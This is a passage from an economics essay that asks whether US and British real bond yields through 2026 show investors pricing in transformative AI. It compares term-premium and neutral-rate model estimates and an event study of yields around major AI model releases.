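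The "taper tantrum" of 2013 began on 22 May, when Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the Fed might soon slow its bond purchases. The ten-year real yield rose from minus 0.64 percent at the start of May to 0.53 percent at the end of June. Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2013*, which summarises the Fed's daily data, puts the year's low at minus 0.74 percent on 5 April and its high at 0.92 percent on 5 September. That rise of 166 basis points in five months is far more than a ten percent chance of extinction could produce, yet Bernanke had told investors nothing new about the economy of the 2020s.

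The panic of March 2020 barely shows in monthly averages of real yields, which were minus 0.11 percent in February and minus 0.12 percent in March. During the panic, investors who needed cash sold even government bonds, and yields jumped until the Fed bought bonds on an enormous scale. Tipswatch's *This week's 10-year TIPS auction has 'potential'* (2022) reports that in July 2022 the Treasury estimated a real yield of 0.57 percent for a coming auction, which would have been the highest at any ten-year auction since March 2020. The yield at the March 2020 auction must therefore have been above 0.57 percent, more than 68 basis points higher than the February average. By April 2020 the monthly average had fallen to minus 0.45 percent.

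The British government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022 without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on ordinary 30-year British government bonds (gilts) rose by more than a percentage point in three trading days. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to gilts. As prices fell, their lenders demanded more security, so the funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England started buying long gilts on 28 September to stop this spiral, and in October it extended the purchases to inflation-linked gilts.

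Three of these four episodes involved forced or panicked selling, and such moves partly reverse within weeks or months. Anyone looking for a lasting change in beliefs can wait for the panic to pass. The taper tantrum is harder to rule out by waiting, because the yield was still at 0.74 percent in December 2013 and did not fall back below 0.4 percent until May 2014.

### From minus 1 percent to almost 3

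The ten-year real yield reached its pandemic low, minus 1.19 percent, on 3 August 2021, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2021*. It was still below minus 1 percent on some days in March 2022, but ended that year at about 1.6 percent, a rise of roughly 260 basis points in under ten months. The largest twelve-month change in the monthly averages was 258 basis points, from November 2021 to November 2022.

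The rise continued more slowly until October 2023, when the yield averaged 2.41 percent. The yield then moved up and down for more than two years without a lasting trend. It fell from 2.28 percent in April 2024 to 1.53 percent that September, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2024*. Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2025* puts it at 2.34 percent on 10 January 2025 and 1.67 percent on 11 September 2025. Each of these three swings was between 67 and 81 basis points, about the size of the effect the standard model gives for a ten percent chance of 30 percent growth.

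The 10-year real yield rose 120 basis points between 27 February and 16 November 2026, from a low of 1.72 percent (Convextrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*) to 2.92 percent (Federal Reserve, *H.15 Selected Interest Rates*, 2026). Monthly averages climbed from 2.04 percent in May to 2.64 percent in September, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) in ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of past data releases.

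Auction results show the same pattern over a full year. Buyers at the ten-year auction of 20 November 2025 accepted a real yield of 1.843 percent (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). On 19 November 2026 they received 2.903 percent, the most at a ten-year auction since July 2002. The difference of 106 basis points happens to be almost exactly the rise that a ten percent chance of extinction should produce, so the size of a move is little evidence of its cause.

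Thirty-year real yields have also risen, though they started the year higher. They averaged 2.52 percent in February and stood at 3.30 percent on 16 November, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, Enna (2026) follows one 30-year bond that the Treasury first sold in February 2026 at a real yield of 2.473 percent, or about $98 for every $100 of inflation-adjusted principal. When the Treasury auctioned more of the bond on 20 August, the price was $88.32 for every $100 of principal. Inflation had raised the principal by about 3 percent, so the bond had lost about 7 percent of its value. A speculator who had bet against it because she feared extinction would have made about 7 percent in six months, before paying the interest due on the bond, whether or not anyone else had come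 to share her fear.

Real yields have fallen slightly since mid-November. *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck, puts them at 2.58 percent for five years, 2.78 percent for ten and 3.19 percent for thirty on 23 November. If these are treated as zero-coupon yields, they imply forward rates of about 3.0 percent for the five years to late 2036 and 3.4 percent for the twenty years after. The ten-year real yield is high for the last two decades but well below its record of 4.41 percent, set in January 2000 near the top of the dot-com boom.

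The ten-year real yield started lower in Britain, at minus 0.2 percent at the end of 2022, compared with 1.6 percent in the United States. Part of that gap exists because payments on British inflation-linked gilts follow the retail price index, which usually rises faster than the consumer price index used in the United States, so investors accept a lower quoted real yield. Financial Express' *10-year Treasury Yield Tops 5%* cites a Goldman Sachs chart from September 2026 in which ordinary long-term yields in Britain, Germany and Japan follow the same upward pattern as American ones.

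### How much came before ChatGPT

The ten-year real yield rose by 259 basis points before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, from an average of minus 1.07 percent in August 2021, the lowest month on record, to 1.52 percent in November 2022. It rose by another 126 basis points between then and 23 November 2026, so about two thirds of the total increase came before ChatGPT's release.

The timing of the later third is also odd if AI explains it. On 27 February 2026, the ten-year real yield was only 20 basis points higher than in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, even though technology companies had announced vast investments and AI systems had become far more capable. Most of the increase since ChatGPT's release came in the nine months after that February date.

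These dates are strong evidence against the view that real yields rose from minus 1 percent to almost 3 percent because investors gradually came to take transformative AI seriously. In the standard model, even if investors had been certain that the chance of transformative AI was ten percent, that belief would explain less than half of the increase that came before ChatGPT.

The dates are weaker evidence about the present level of yields. Some investors knew about earlier language models and may have changed their minds before the public did. More importantly, yields may be staying high for a different reason than the one that first raised them. In November 2022 the Fed's target for its short-term rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent, and traders expected about one more percentage point of increases. In November 2026 the target range is the same and traders again expect about one more point,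 yet the ten-year real yield is 126 basis points higher than it was then. Near-term Fed policy therefore doesn't explain the difference, which is large enough to include the effect of a ten percent chance of transformative AI, but also large enough to include several other effects.

Real yields were flat between 2022 and early 2026, but beliefs about AI could still have changed. Inflation was falling for much of that time, and the Fed began to cut its rate in September 2024. If both lowered real yields, they could have offset a rise caused by growing expectations of AI.

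### Central banks, deficits and data centres

Most economists attribute the 2022 rise mainly to central banks. Consumer prices were rising at their fastest pace in 40 years, and the Fed raised its short-term rate from near zero in March to above 4 percent in December. A long real yield depends partly on the short rates that investors expect over the life of the bond, so it rises when they expect higher rates to last.

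Something similar is happening again. The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, raised the price of oil, and consumer prices in August were 3.4 percent higher than a year earlier. On 10 November the government reported that prices had risen 0.4 percent in October, slightly more than economists had expected. RTTNews' *Treasuries Move Sharply Lower Following Hotter-Than-Expected Inflation Data* (2026) reports that Fed governor Christopher Waller said the same day that he was leaning towards a rate increase in December, and that a larger one would deserve consideration if inflation exceeded estimates. The ordinary ten-year yield rose 11.9 basis points that day.

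After the inflation news, the ten-year real yield rose by 12 basis points, from 2.66 to 2.78 percent, and by 13 November it had reached 2.91. Meanwhile, the average inflation rate implied by bond prices, which is the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields, stayed between 2.20 and 2.24 percent. Another aktiencheck article, also called *US-Anleihen* (2026), concludes that investors wanted compensation for a tougher Fed, not for higher inflation. Inflation news can therefore strongly affect a market measure of the real rate, even though inflation-linked bonds protect their owners from inflation itself.

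Central banks have also affected long yields through the bonds they own. In 2022 the Fed stopped replacing many of its bonds as they matured, and the Bank of England went further and began to sell gilts. Private investors then had to hold more government debt, and presumably wanted a higher return for it. This plausibly contributed to the rise in yields in 2022 and 2023. It explains the start of the 2026 rise less well, since the Fed had stopped shrinking its holdings in December 2025.

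The Treasury has recently tried the opposite. In August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and pay for them by issuing short-term debt. Enna reports that ordinary and real 30-year yields both fell by about 9 basis points, then partly recovered by the next morning. He estimates the additional purchases at only about $2 billion a week. It is risky to read much into small changes in real yields when such a small programme could move the 30-year yield by 9 basis points, even briefly.

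Government borrowing is a third possible cause. The federal deficit reached $1.99 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, 12 percent more than the year before, and the government paid $1.05 trillion in net interest, according to Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*. The article also cites Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, who thinks that investors are asking for higher yields because they worry about public debt, and that borrowing by AI companies has little to do with it.

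Brooks bases his argument on a fall in AI shares after the midterm elections of November 2026. Ten-year and two-year Treasury yields fell as investors looked for safety. Brooks reasons that if enthusiasm for AI had been holding up long-term yields, the forward rate for the ten years starting a decade from now should have fallen too. It didn't, so he concludes that worries about public debt are keeping it high.

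Brooks's comparison is clever, but it shows less than he wants. In a single bad week for shares, investors may come to doubt the profits of particular companies without changing their views about economic growth in the late 2030s. The forward rate he examines covers roughly 2036 to 2046, and people who expect transformative AI within twenty years would want a higher return over that same period. A forward rate that stays high when technology shares fall is therefore consistent with either fear of government debt or belief in a distant AI boom. His test works better against the narrower claim that corporate borrowing has driven yields up.

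The timing also counts against that claim. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued an average of less than $30 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the New York Times' *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields*. They issued more than $100 billion in 2025 and over $200 billion in about the first eight months of 2026. Whatever effect this borrowing has on yields now, it was far too small to explain their rise in 2022 and 2023.

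Lotfi Karoui, a strategist at the bond manager PIMCO, argues in Asianet Newsable's *AI Capex Cycle Is Pushing Real Yields Higher, Says PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui* that AI investment raises real yields whether or not companies borrow to fund it. A company that builds a data centre with its profits is using savings it could have lent to someone else. On this view, AI may have affected yields before the borrowing began, though Karoui doesn't estimate by how much.

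The Dutch bank ING estimates that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, behind inflation and government deficits, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. ING attributes roughly 70 percent of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and growth and about 25 percent to corporate borrowing. If the same proportions applied to the ten-year real yield's 120-basis-point rise between February and November, AI would account for 24 basis points, including about 17 from expectations of growth.

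Seventeen basis points would be a small effect, and the estimate is uncertain because it depends on ING's model of how yields would have moved without AI. The analysts are also describing ordinary growth, and none of them mentions growth of 30 percent a year or human extinction.

Any division of changes in real yields among causes also depends on where one draws the lines between those causes. Kevin Warsh told Congress in 2026 that the AI investment boom was a major source of pressure on prices, because of the rapid construction of data centres and strong demand for software and equipment. He also believes that AI will eventually lower production costs, so it may raise prices now and lower them later. If he is right about the present, AI investment raises inflation, which leads the Fed to tighten policy, which in turn raises real yields. An analyst could correctly attribute that increase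 to AI, to inflation or to the Fed.

### The moves in basis points

| Period | Real yield at start | Real yield at end | Change in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2008, monthly averages | 1.85% | 2.89% | +104 |
| November 2008 to March 2009, monthly averages | 2.89% | 1.71% | −118 |
| 5 April to 5 September 2013 | −0.74% | 0.92% | +166 |
| February average to the auction of March 2020 | −0.11% | above 0.57% | more than +68 |
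| Britain, three trading days from 23 September 2022 (ordinary 30-year gilts) | – | – | more than +100 |
| March to end of December 2022 | below −1% | about 1.6% | about +260 |
| November 2022 to October 2023, monthly averages | 1.52% | 2.41% | +89 |
| October 2023 average to 27 February 2026 | 2.41% | 1.72% | −69 |
| 27 February to 16 November 2026 | 1.72% | 2.92% | +120 |

*American ten-year real yields, except in the row for Britain.*

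## Estimates of the term premium and the neutral rate

One could try to measure how much of today's real yield comes from beliefs about AI by estimating everything else and subtracting it. Two kinds of economic model could help. Term-structure models divide a yield into the short-term rates investors expect and the premiums they ask for. Macroeconomic models estimate the neutral rate from growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. But the models' estimates differ by about as much as a ten percent chance of extinction should move the ten-year yield, and the models may also attribute the effect of beliefs about AI to the wrong part of the yield.

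### Splitting a yield

The ten-year yield is the average short rate investors expect over the next decade plus the term premium, their extra reward for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. For inflation-linked bonds, Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, add a third part, because these bonds are harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries:

TIPS yield = expected average real short rate + real term premium + liquidity premium

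Only the yield on the left is observable. To estimate the rest, economists summarise the yields on each date with a few numbers, called factors, which roughly describe how high yields are and how steeply they rise with maturity. They estimate from past data how the factors change over time, and use this to forecast the short rate for the next ten years. The estimated premium is the yield minus the average forecast short rate, so any error in that average causes an equal and opposite error in the premium.

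The forecast depends heavily on how quickly rates return to their long-run average. Suppose the short rate and the ten-year yield are both 4 percent, and the short rate's long-run average is 2 percent. If half of the gap between the short rate and its long-run average closes every two years, the short rate should average 2.56 percent over the decade, which leaves a premium of 1.44 percentage points. If half of the gap takes ten years to close, the expected average is 3.44 percent and the premium is only 0.56 points. The two estimates of the premium differ by 0.88 points for the same bond at the same price.

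Past data provide little evidence about which speed is right. Interest rates can drift in one direction for decades, so even a long sample contains few complete returns to the average.

### Why the leading models disagree

Two of the best-known estimates of the term premium come from the Federal Reserve. Adrian and Crump (2014) announced daily estimates back to 1961, from a model they built with Emanuel Moench at the New York Fed. Kim and Wright (2005) described the model used by the Federal Reserve Board's staff.

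*Robustness of long-maturity term premium estimates* (Li, Meldrum and Rodriguez, 2017) examines why the two models disagree. Adrian, Crump and Moench use five factors and only yields, starting in 1961. Kim and Wright use three factors, yields since 1990, and professional forecasters' predictions of the three-month Treasury bill rate up to 11 years ahead. Li and colleagues estimated hybrids of the two models and found that the forecasts explain most of the disagreement. Adding forecasts to Adrian, Crump and Moench's model made its premiums almost identical to Kim and Wright's, while the number of factors and the estimation technique mattered much less.

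A model that uses only yields tends to overstate how quickly rates return to their average. Its long-range forecasts then hardly move, so most changes in long yields show up as changes in the term premium. The estimated premium can also change a lot if the data start in 1990 instead of 1961. Including forecasters' predictions reduces both problems, but the average forecaster may not agree with the investors whose trades set bond prices. Monthly changes in the two models' premiums have a correlation of about 0.7, so the estimates usually rise and fall together, though they have sometimes had opposite signs.

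Kim and Wright's estimate of the ten-year term premium was 0.65 percent on 24 April 2026, according to FRED's *Term Premium on a 10 Year Zero Coupon Bond*. A third model, by Christensen and Rudebusch, uses only ordinary Treasury yields from 1987 onward. The San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* gives the model's latest results.

| | 20 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 | Change in basis points |
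|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year zero-coupon yield | 4.17% | 5.04% | +87 |
| Expected short rate, ten-year average | 3.06% | 3.72% | +66 |
| Term premium | 1.11% | 1.31% | +20 |

*Ordinary Treasury bonds. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.*

Unless this premium dipped sharply in the spring, it was about half a percentage point above Kim and Wright's in April.

Expected short rates account for about three quarters of the past year's rise in this model, and their increase reflects more than the Fed's next moves. The model's two-year and ten-year averages imply that the expected short rate for the third to tenth years rose from 2.97 to 3.53 percent, or 56 basis points. Changed beliefs about AI could have contributed to that increase, but so could changed views of inflation or the neutral rate.

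### Dividing the rise in real yields since 2020

*Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much* (Covitz and Engstrom, 2026) found that the one-year forward rate nine years ahead had risen more over the previous five years than in any five-year period since the late 1970s and early 1980s. A forward rate that distant should depend little on the Fed's policy rate this year, so either investors had changed their long-run expectations or they wanted larger premiums.

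Christensen and Rudebusch compare four term-structure models that estimate the average real short rate investors expect five to ten years ahead, which many economists treat as the market's estimate of the neutral rate. D'Amico, Kim and Wei's model, which Kim and colleagues updated, uses ordinary and inflation-linked bonds (TIPS), inflation data and surveys, and allows for a liquidity premium on TIPS. Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch's model omits this premium. The other two models use only TIPS prices, so errors in estimating expected inflation don't affect them, and one of the two adjusts for liquidity.

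All four estimates have risen since 2020 or 2021, mostly by 2023, but on any given date they differ by about a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch publish average daily changes, which we can use to calculate roughly how much of the rise in real yields each model assigns to expected short rates.

| Model | Rise in expected real short rate, from its low to September 2025 | Rise from January 2020 to September 2025 |
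|---|---|---|
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | 147 | about 90 |
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | 96 | about 60 |
| TIPS only, no liquidity adjustment | 123 | about 60 |
| TIPS only, with liquidity adjustment | 100 | about 35 |

*Basis points. The last column is inferred from rounded daily averages.*

The forward TIPS yield for the same five years rose by about 200 basis points between January 2020 and September 2025. Expected short rates therefore account for between a sixth and nearly half of the rise. The remaining 110 to 165 basis points are premiums or model error.

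The liquidity premium is probably a small part of that remainder, at least in calm markets. In D'Amico, Kim and Wei's model, it was around 1 percent until 2003, while TIPS were still fairly new, and fell to about zero by 2005. The Federal Reserve Board's *Tips from TIPS* (2019) describes a sharp peak in 2008 and 2009, followed by a return to about zero. That peak helps explain why real yields jumped after Lehman Brothers failed. The last two rows of the table suggest that liquidity still matters a little, since adjusting for it lowers the estimated rise in expected short rates by about 25 basis points.

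### Estimating the neutral rate from growth and inflation

Holston, Laubach and Williams avoid bond yields altogether. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* publishes their estimates, which use only GDP, inflation and the Fed's policy rate. ("Natural rate" and "r-star" are other names for the neutral rate.)

Their method infers the neutral rate from how the economy responds to interest rates. If the Fed holds the real short rate at 2 percent and the economy grows faster than its trend while inflation rises, the neutral rate was probably above 2 percent. If output falls short of its trend and inflation slows, the neutral rate was probably lower. One equation relates output to the gap between the actual and neutral rates, and another relates inflation to output. The neutral rate has one part that follows trend growth and another that covers everything else. A statistical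 procedure revises both parts each quarter according to how far output and inflation differed from the forecast.

Estimates of the neutral rate are imprecise because even a large change in it may have only a small effect on output. Suppose that a real rate one percentage point above neutral lowers output by 0.1 percent the following quarter. If output is then 0.1 percent higher than forecast, the neutral rate may be a full point higher than the model assumed, or exporters may just have had a good quarter. It takes years of data to tell these explanations apart. The pandemic made this harder, and in 2023 Holston and colleagues adapted the model to allow for a lasting disruption to supply.

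Their estimate was 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and a little under 1 percent in the last, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026). Hartley's *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* (2026) warns that the standard errors of such estimates can reach several percentage points. Even a standard error of one point would give a 95 percent interval of about -1 to 3 percent.

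An older model by Laubach and Williams uses almost the same method as the Holston, Laubach and Williams model but gave 1.4 percent in early 2025, and Continuum Economics' *Taylor Rules for Uncertain Times* cites a more recent value of 1.7 percent. Lubik and Matthes's model, a common alternative, gave 1.8 percent in early 2025, one percentage point above the Holston, Laubach and Williams estimate. A New York Fed model of global interest rates put the American neutral rate at 0.46 percent in 2024.

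Estimates of the neutral rate differ partly because they define it differently. The San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026), by Vasco Cúrdia, estimates a rate that reflects conditions over the next five years or so, and puts it at about 1.5 percent. This measure fell by almost four percentage points during the pandemic, while Holston, Laubach and Williams's estimate barely moved. Their method tracks lasting changes and filters out most temporary ones.

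### What central banks make of it

In August 2026, Fed economists disagreed about whether policy was stimulating the economy. The Fed's target for its policy rate was between 3.5 and 3.75 percent. After subtracting inflation of 3 percent, Cúrdia got a rate below his neutral rate of 1.5 percent and concluded that policy was somewhat loose. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reports that Fed policymakers' own long-run estimates put the same policy rate perhaps half a point above neutral.

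At the midpoint of the target range, the two views are about 1.4 points apart. Different estimates of the neutral rate account for only 0.4 points of that gap, since the policymakers' median long-run rate of 3.1 percent, minus the Fed's 2 percent inflation target, gives a real neutral rate of 1.1 percent. The other point comes from subtracting 3 percent inflation in one case and 2 percent in the other.

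Members of the Fed's policy committee differ widely around their median estimate of the long-run policy rate. Governor Christopher Waller told Hartley in August 2025 that their estimates ran from about 2.5 to nearly 4 percent. The St. Louis Fed article recommends averaging several measures of the neutral rate because nobody knows its true value. The six measures it uses ranged from just under 1 percent to just over 3 percent at the end of 2025 and averaged 1.43 percent. Cúrdia also cautions that the uncertainty around his estimate "remains high".

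Economists also disagree about how much the neutral rate has risen. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate roughly one percentage point since 2020. The New York Fed's *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (2025), by Sophia Cho and John Williams, the bank's president, puts the increase at a quarter to half a point since 2018. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the first starts from a pandemic low and the second from a more normal year.

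### Subtracting the neutral rate

Between the third quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2025, the forward TIPS yield for years five to ten rose 150 basis points, from 0.9 to 2.4 percent. Based on Cho and Williams's comparison of 11 models, the last column below shows how much of that increase remains after subtracting the change in the neutral rate.

| Model | Neutral rate, 2018 | Neutral rate, 2025 | Rise in forward yield left over, in basis points |
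|---|---|---|---|
| Del Negro and others | 1.2% | 1.0% | 170 |
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | 1.6% | 1.5% | 160 |
| Holston, Laubach and Williams | 0.6% | 0.8% | 130 |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | 0.8% | 1.3% | 100 |
| Lubik and Matthes | 1.2% | 1.8% | 90 |
| Ajello, Benzoni and Chyruk | −0.1% | 1.7% | −30 |

*Six of the 11 models in the New York Fed article.*

An analyst using the first model could attribute as much as 170 basis points to beliefs about AI, considerably more than a ten percent chance of extinction should produce. The last model leaves nothing for those beliefs to explain, although both models start from the same change in bond prices.

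Cho and Williams suggest relying more on macroeconomic models than on bond prices. They tested how well different measures had predicted the real policy rate three years later, and found that the forward TIPS yield had essentially no predictive power. The estimate from Holston, Laubach and Williams's model did best, and adding D'Amico, Kim and Wei's measure to it didn't improve the forecast. Williams helped to develop the best-performing model, but even its forecasts weren't very accurate, with a typical error of 1.9 percentage points.

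This test is sensible for a central bank but poor at detecting a small chance of an extraordinary event. If investors had correctly priced in a ten percent chance of a boom, their forecasts would have been too high in the 90 percent of cases where no boom came. Economists call this a peso problem, after the years in which currency traders priced in a Mexican devaluation before it happened. An analyst who discards bond prices because they have been poor forecasts might be discarding evidence that investors held such a belief.

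### Where fear of extinction would appear

Suppose investors see a ten percent chance of extinction by the end of 2036, spread evenly over the years. In the standard model, this raises both short and long real rates by 105 basis points for as long as the world survives, so it raises expected short rates and leaves the term premium unchanged.

But the Fed sets short rates, and its officials may not share this fear. People who wanted to save less would spend more at the old interest rate, inflation would rise, and the Fed would eventually have to raise its policy rate to contain it. Suppose the Fed raises that rate by 105 basis points and the ten-year yield rises by the same amount.

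The simple forecasting model that opens this section would then divide the increase incorrectly, because it assumes that any change in the short rate fades. If half of the gap closes every two years, expected short rates account for only 29 basis points of the rise in the ten-year yield, and the other 76 appear as a term premium. If half of the gap takes ten years to close, expected short rates account for 76 basis points and the term premium for 29.

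The mistake is worse if the danger starts only in 2031. The danger would not raise short rates before then, so a model that forecasts from today's short rate would attribute the entire increase in the ten-year yield to the term premium. The published models also use long yields in their forecasts, so they might attribute some of the increase to expected short rates. But they would do so only to the extent that similar changes in long yields preceded higher short rates in the past, and no past change reflected a growing risk of extinction.

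### Where a boom would appear

With a ten percent chance of 30 percent growth, short rates do not change until the boom begins and then, with γ = 1, jump by 28 percentage points. The expected average short rate over the next ten years rises by 142 basis points, but the ten-year yield rises by only 70.

By the usual definition, then, the term premium falls by 72 basis points.

A survey could easily give the opposite answer. A forecaster who reports the most likely path of short rates, rather than the average path, would report no change, since there will probably be no boom. Anyone who subtracted this forecast from the ten-year yield would conclude that the term premium had risen by 70 basis points. The same belief about AI can therefore lower the estimated premium by 72 basis points or raise it by 70, depending on what the forecaster means by "expect". The standard models can't represent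 this difference because they assume that interest rates follow a bell curve, where the average and most likely values are the same.

Some news about AI seems to end up in the term premium. PIMCO applied D'Amico, Kim and Wei's model to the days when companies released new AI models, and found that changes in term premiums explained about half of the movement in long-term yields. Removing the premium before looking for AI's effect would discard about half of this evidence, but the premium also reflects investors' worries about inflation and public debt.

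The effect of subtracting the neutral rate from bond yields depends on which estimate is used. A belief about AI in the 2030s would change Holston, Laubach and Williams's estimate only if it affected spending or inflation today, so subtracting their estimate would leave most of the belief's effect on yields in place, as the analyst wants. Subtracting a policymaker's estimate could remove some of that effect. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who expects AI to raise the neutral rate, said in 2026 that he had raised his own estimate modestly the year before because of higher productivity.

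### What forecasters expect

Surveys of long-run interest rates avoid the term premium because respondents state their expectations directly. Hartley collected the answers that financial firms gave to four central banks. The New York Fed asks for the long-run level of its policy rate, and the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada ask for the neutral rate. The European Central Bank asks for the most likely level of its policy rate in the long run, so the answers leave out a boom that respondents consider unlikely.

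British respondents raised their median estimate of the neutral rate from 1.25 percent in March 2022 to 3.25 percent in early 2024. In the euro area, the median rose from 1 percent in 2021 to 2 percent in 2024. Policy rates also rose steeply over this period. Respondents may have concluded that the neutral rate was higher because the economy coped with high rates, or they may simply have extrapolated from the rise in policy rates.

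American firms also seem to follow the Fed closely, or the Fed follows them. Since 2012, the median answer in the New York Fed's survey of bond dealers has stayed within 0.42 points of the policy committee's long-run estimate, and mostly within 0.13 points. The survey is therefore hardly an independent check on policymakers.

Forecasters and policymakers probably have not included a ten percent chance of extinction, because the committee's median estimate of the neutral rate is 1.1 percent after inflation. If they had, the neutral rate without that risk would be only about zero. In 2018 the median estimate was 0.8 percent among the macroeconomic models that Cho and Williams compare and 0.6 percent among the term-structure models, and most of these estimates have risen since. The rate without extinction risk could have fallen to zero for other reasons, but the models provide no evidence that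 it did.

Bond investors could still believe in a risk that forecasters ignore. The forward TIPS yield was 2.4 percent in early 2025, more than a percentage point above most estimates of the neutral rate. A ten percent chance of extinction would produce a gap of about this size, but ordinary term premiums would too.

### How uncertain the baseline is

On 23 November 2026, the ten-year real yield was 2.78 percent. A rough estimate of the ten-year baseline rate for that date might start with a neutral rate between 0.9 and 1.8 percent. The nominal ten-year term premium was 0.65 percent in Kim and Wright's model in April and 1.31 percent in the San Francisco Fed's in November. Kim and Wright found that about two thirds of the fall in term premiums after mid-2004 came from the real part. If the same share of the present premium is real, the real term premium is between 0.4 and 0.9 percent.

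These figures give a baseline between about 1.3 and 2.7 percent. The remainder is between 10 and 145 basis points, so the effect of AI might be almost zero or larger than a ten percent chance of extinction would produce. This range assumes that beliefs about AI don't affect estimates of the term premium, which is doubtful because economists derive those estimates from yields that might already reflect such beliefs. The range also ignores the liquidity premium and the Fed's current policy, which could keep short rates above neutral for some years.

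The spread between models gives a more systematic estimate of the uncertainty. The 11 neutral rates for early 2025 have a standard deviation of 43 basis points. That probably understates the error, because the models share much of their data and could all be wrong in the same direction. Given the standard errors Hartley reports, 100 basis points is a reasonable pessimistic figure, though not the worst possible. The disagreement about term premiums suggests an error of 30 to 50 basis points in the real premium, and the liquidity premium might add 10 to 25 basis points in calm markets.

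If these errors are independent, the combined standard error is between √(43² + 30² + 10²) = 53 and √(100² + 50² + 25²) = 115 basis points. It would be larger if the errors tended to go in the same direction. Using changes in the neutral rate instead of its level doesn't help, because the 11 estimates of the change from 2018 to 2025 have a standard deviation of 52 basis points.

A reasonable middle value for the baseline's standard error is about 75 basis points. A 90 percent range would then extend about 120 basis points on either side of the best estimate. It would extend about 90 basis points with the lower standard error and about 190 with the higher one.

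## Bond yields around AI model releases

An analyst can avoid estimating the baseline rate by measuring how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. If she subtracts the ten-year real yield three weeks before a major AI release from the yield three weeks after it, most of the baseline cancels out. Andrews and Farboodi carried out this kind of comparison, called an event study, for 30 release dates and found that yields tended to fall. In the standard model, yields should rise if a release makes transformative AI seem more likely.

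### How subtraction removes the baseline

A bond's price is the average weight that investors put on its payment, P = E[M]. Let E₋ be that average before the release and E₊ the average afterwards. Then

P₊ − P₋ ≈ E₊[M] − E₋[M]

The difference contains only what investors changed their minds about. (The equation is approximate because the bond also gets a few weeks older, which hardly matters if it has ten years to run.)

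Investors also learn about inflation, wars and the Federal Reserve in those weeks. If the ten-year real yield typically changes by about 5 basis points a day, and daily changes are independent, it typically changes by about 27 basis points over 30 trading days. A single release is therefore almost useless as evidence. But there is no obvious reason for other news to push yields the same way around every release, so much of its effect averages out. With 30 non-overlapping windows, the typical error in the average would be 27/√30, or about 5 basis points, compared with about 75 for the baseline. The actual error is larger because the windows overlap.

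### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi use the dates of major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. The 30 dates run from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and 16 are in 2025. Some outsiders see a model before the public does, so the windows start 15 or 30 trading days before each release and end the same number of days after it.

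They handle overlapping windows with a regression:

Δyₜ = Σ_τ Σⱼ αⱼ × 1{t = τ + j} + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change in a yield on day t, τ runs over the release dates, and j counts trading days from a release. The term in braces equals 1 if day t is j days after release τ and 0 otherwise, and εₜ is everything else. A day five days after one release and ten before another is assigned α₅ + α₋₁₀. Adding the αs across the window gives the total change in the yield around a typical release.

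Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to see whether chance could explain the result. In the permutation test, they draw 5,000 sets of fake release dates, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and rerun the regression on each set. The p-value is the share of these sets that produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. The test assumes that release dates within a year are random, which would be wrong if one company hurried out a model because a rival had just released one.

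The time-shift test doesn't need that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. But it assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs yields from long after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

### Falling yields and faster progress

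On a simple average across AI model releases, Treasury yields at some maturities fell more than ten basis points from their level 30 trading days before the release and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

To find out what kind of news each release brought, Andrews and Farboodi looked at Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first general AI system. That date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

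| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

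*P-values, corrected for testing many maturities and both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds.*

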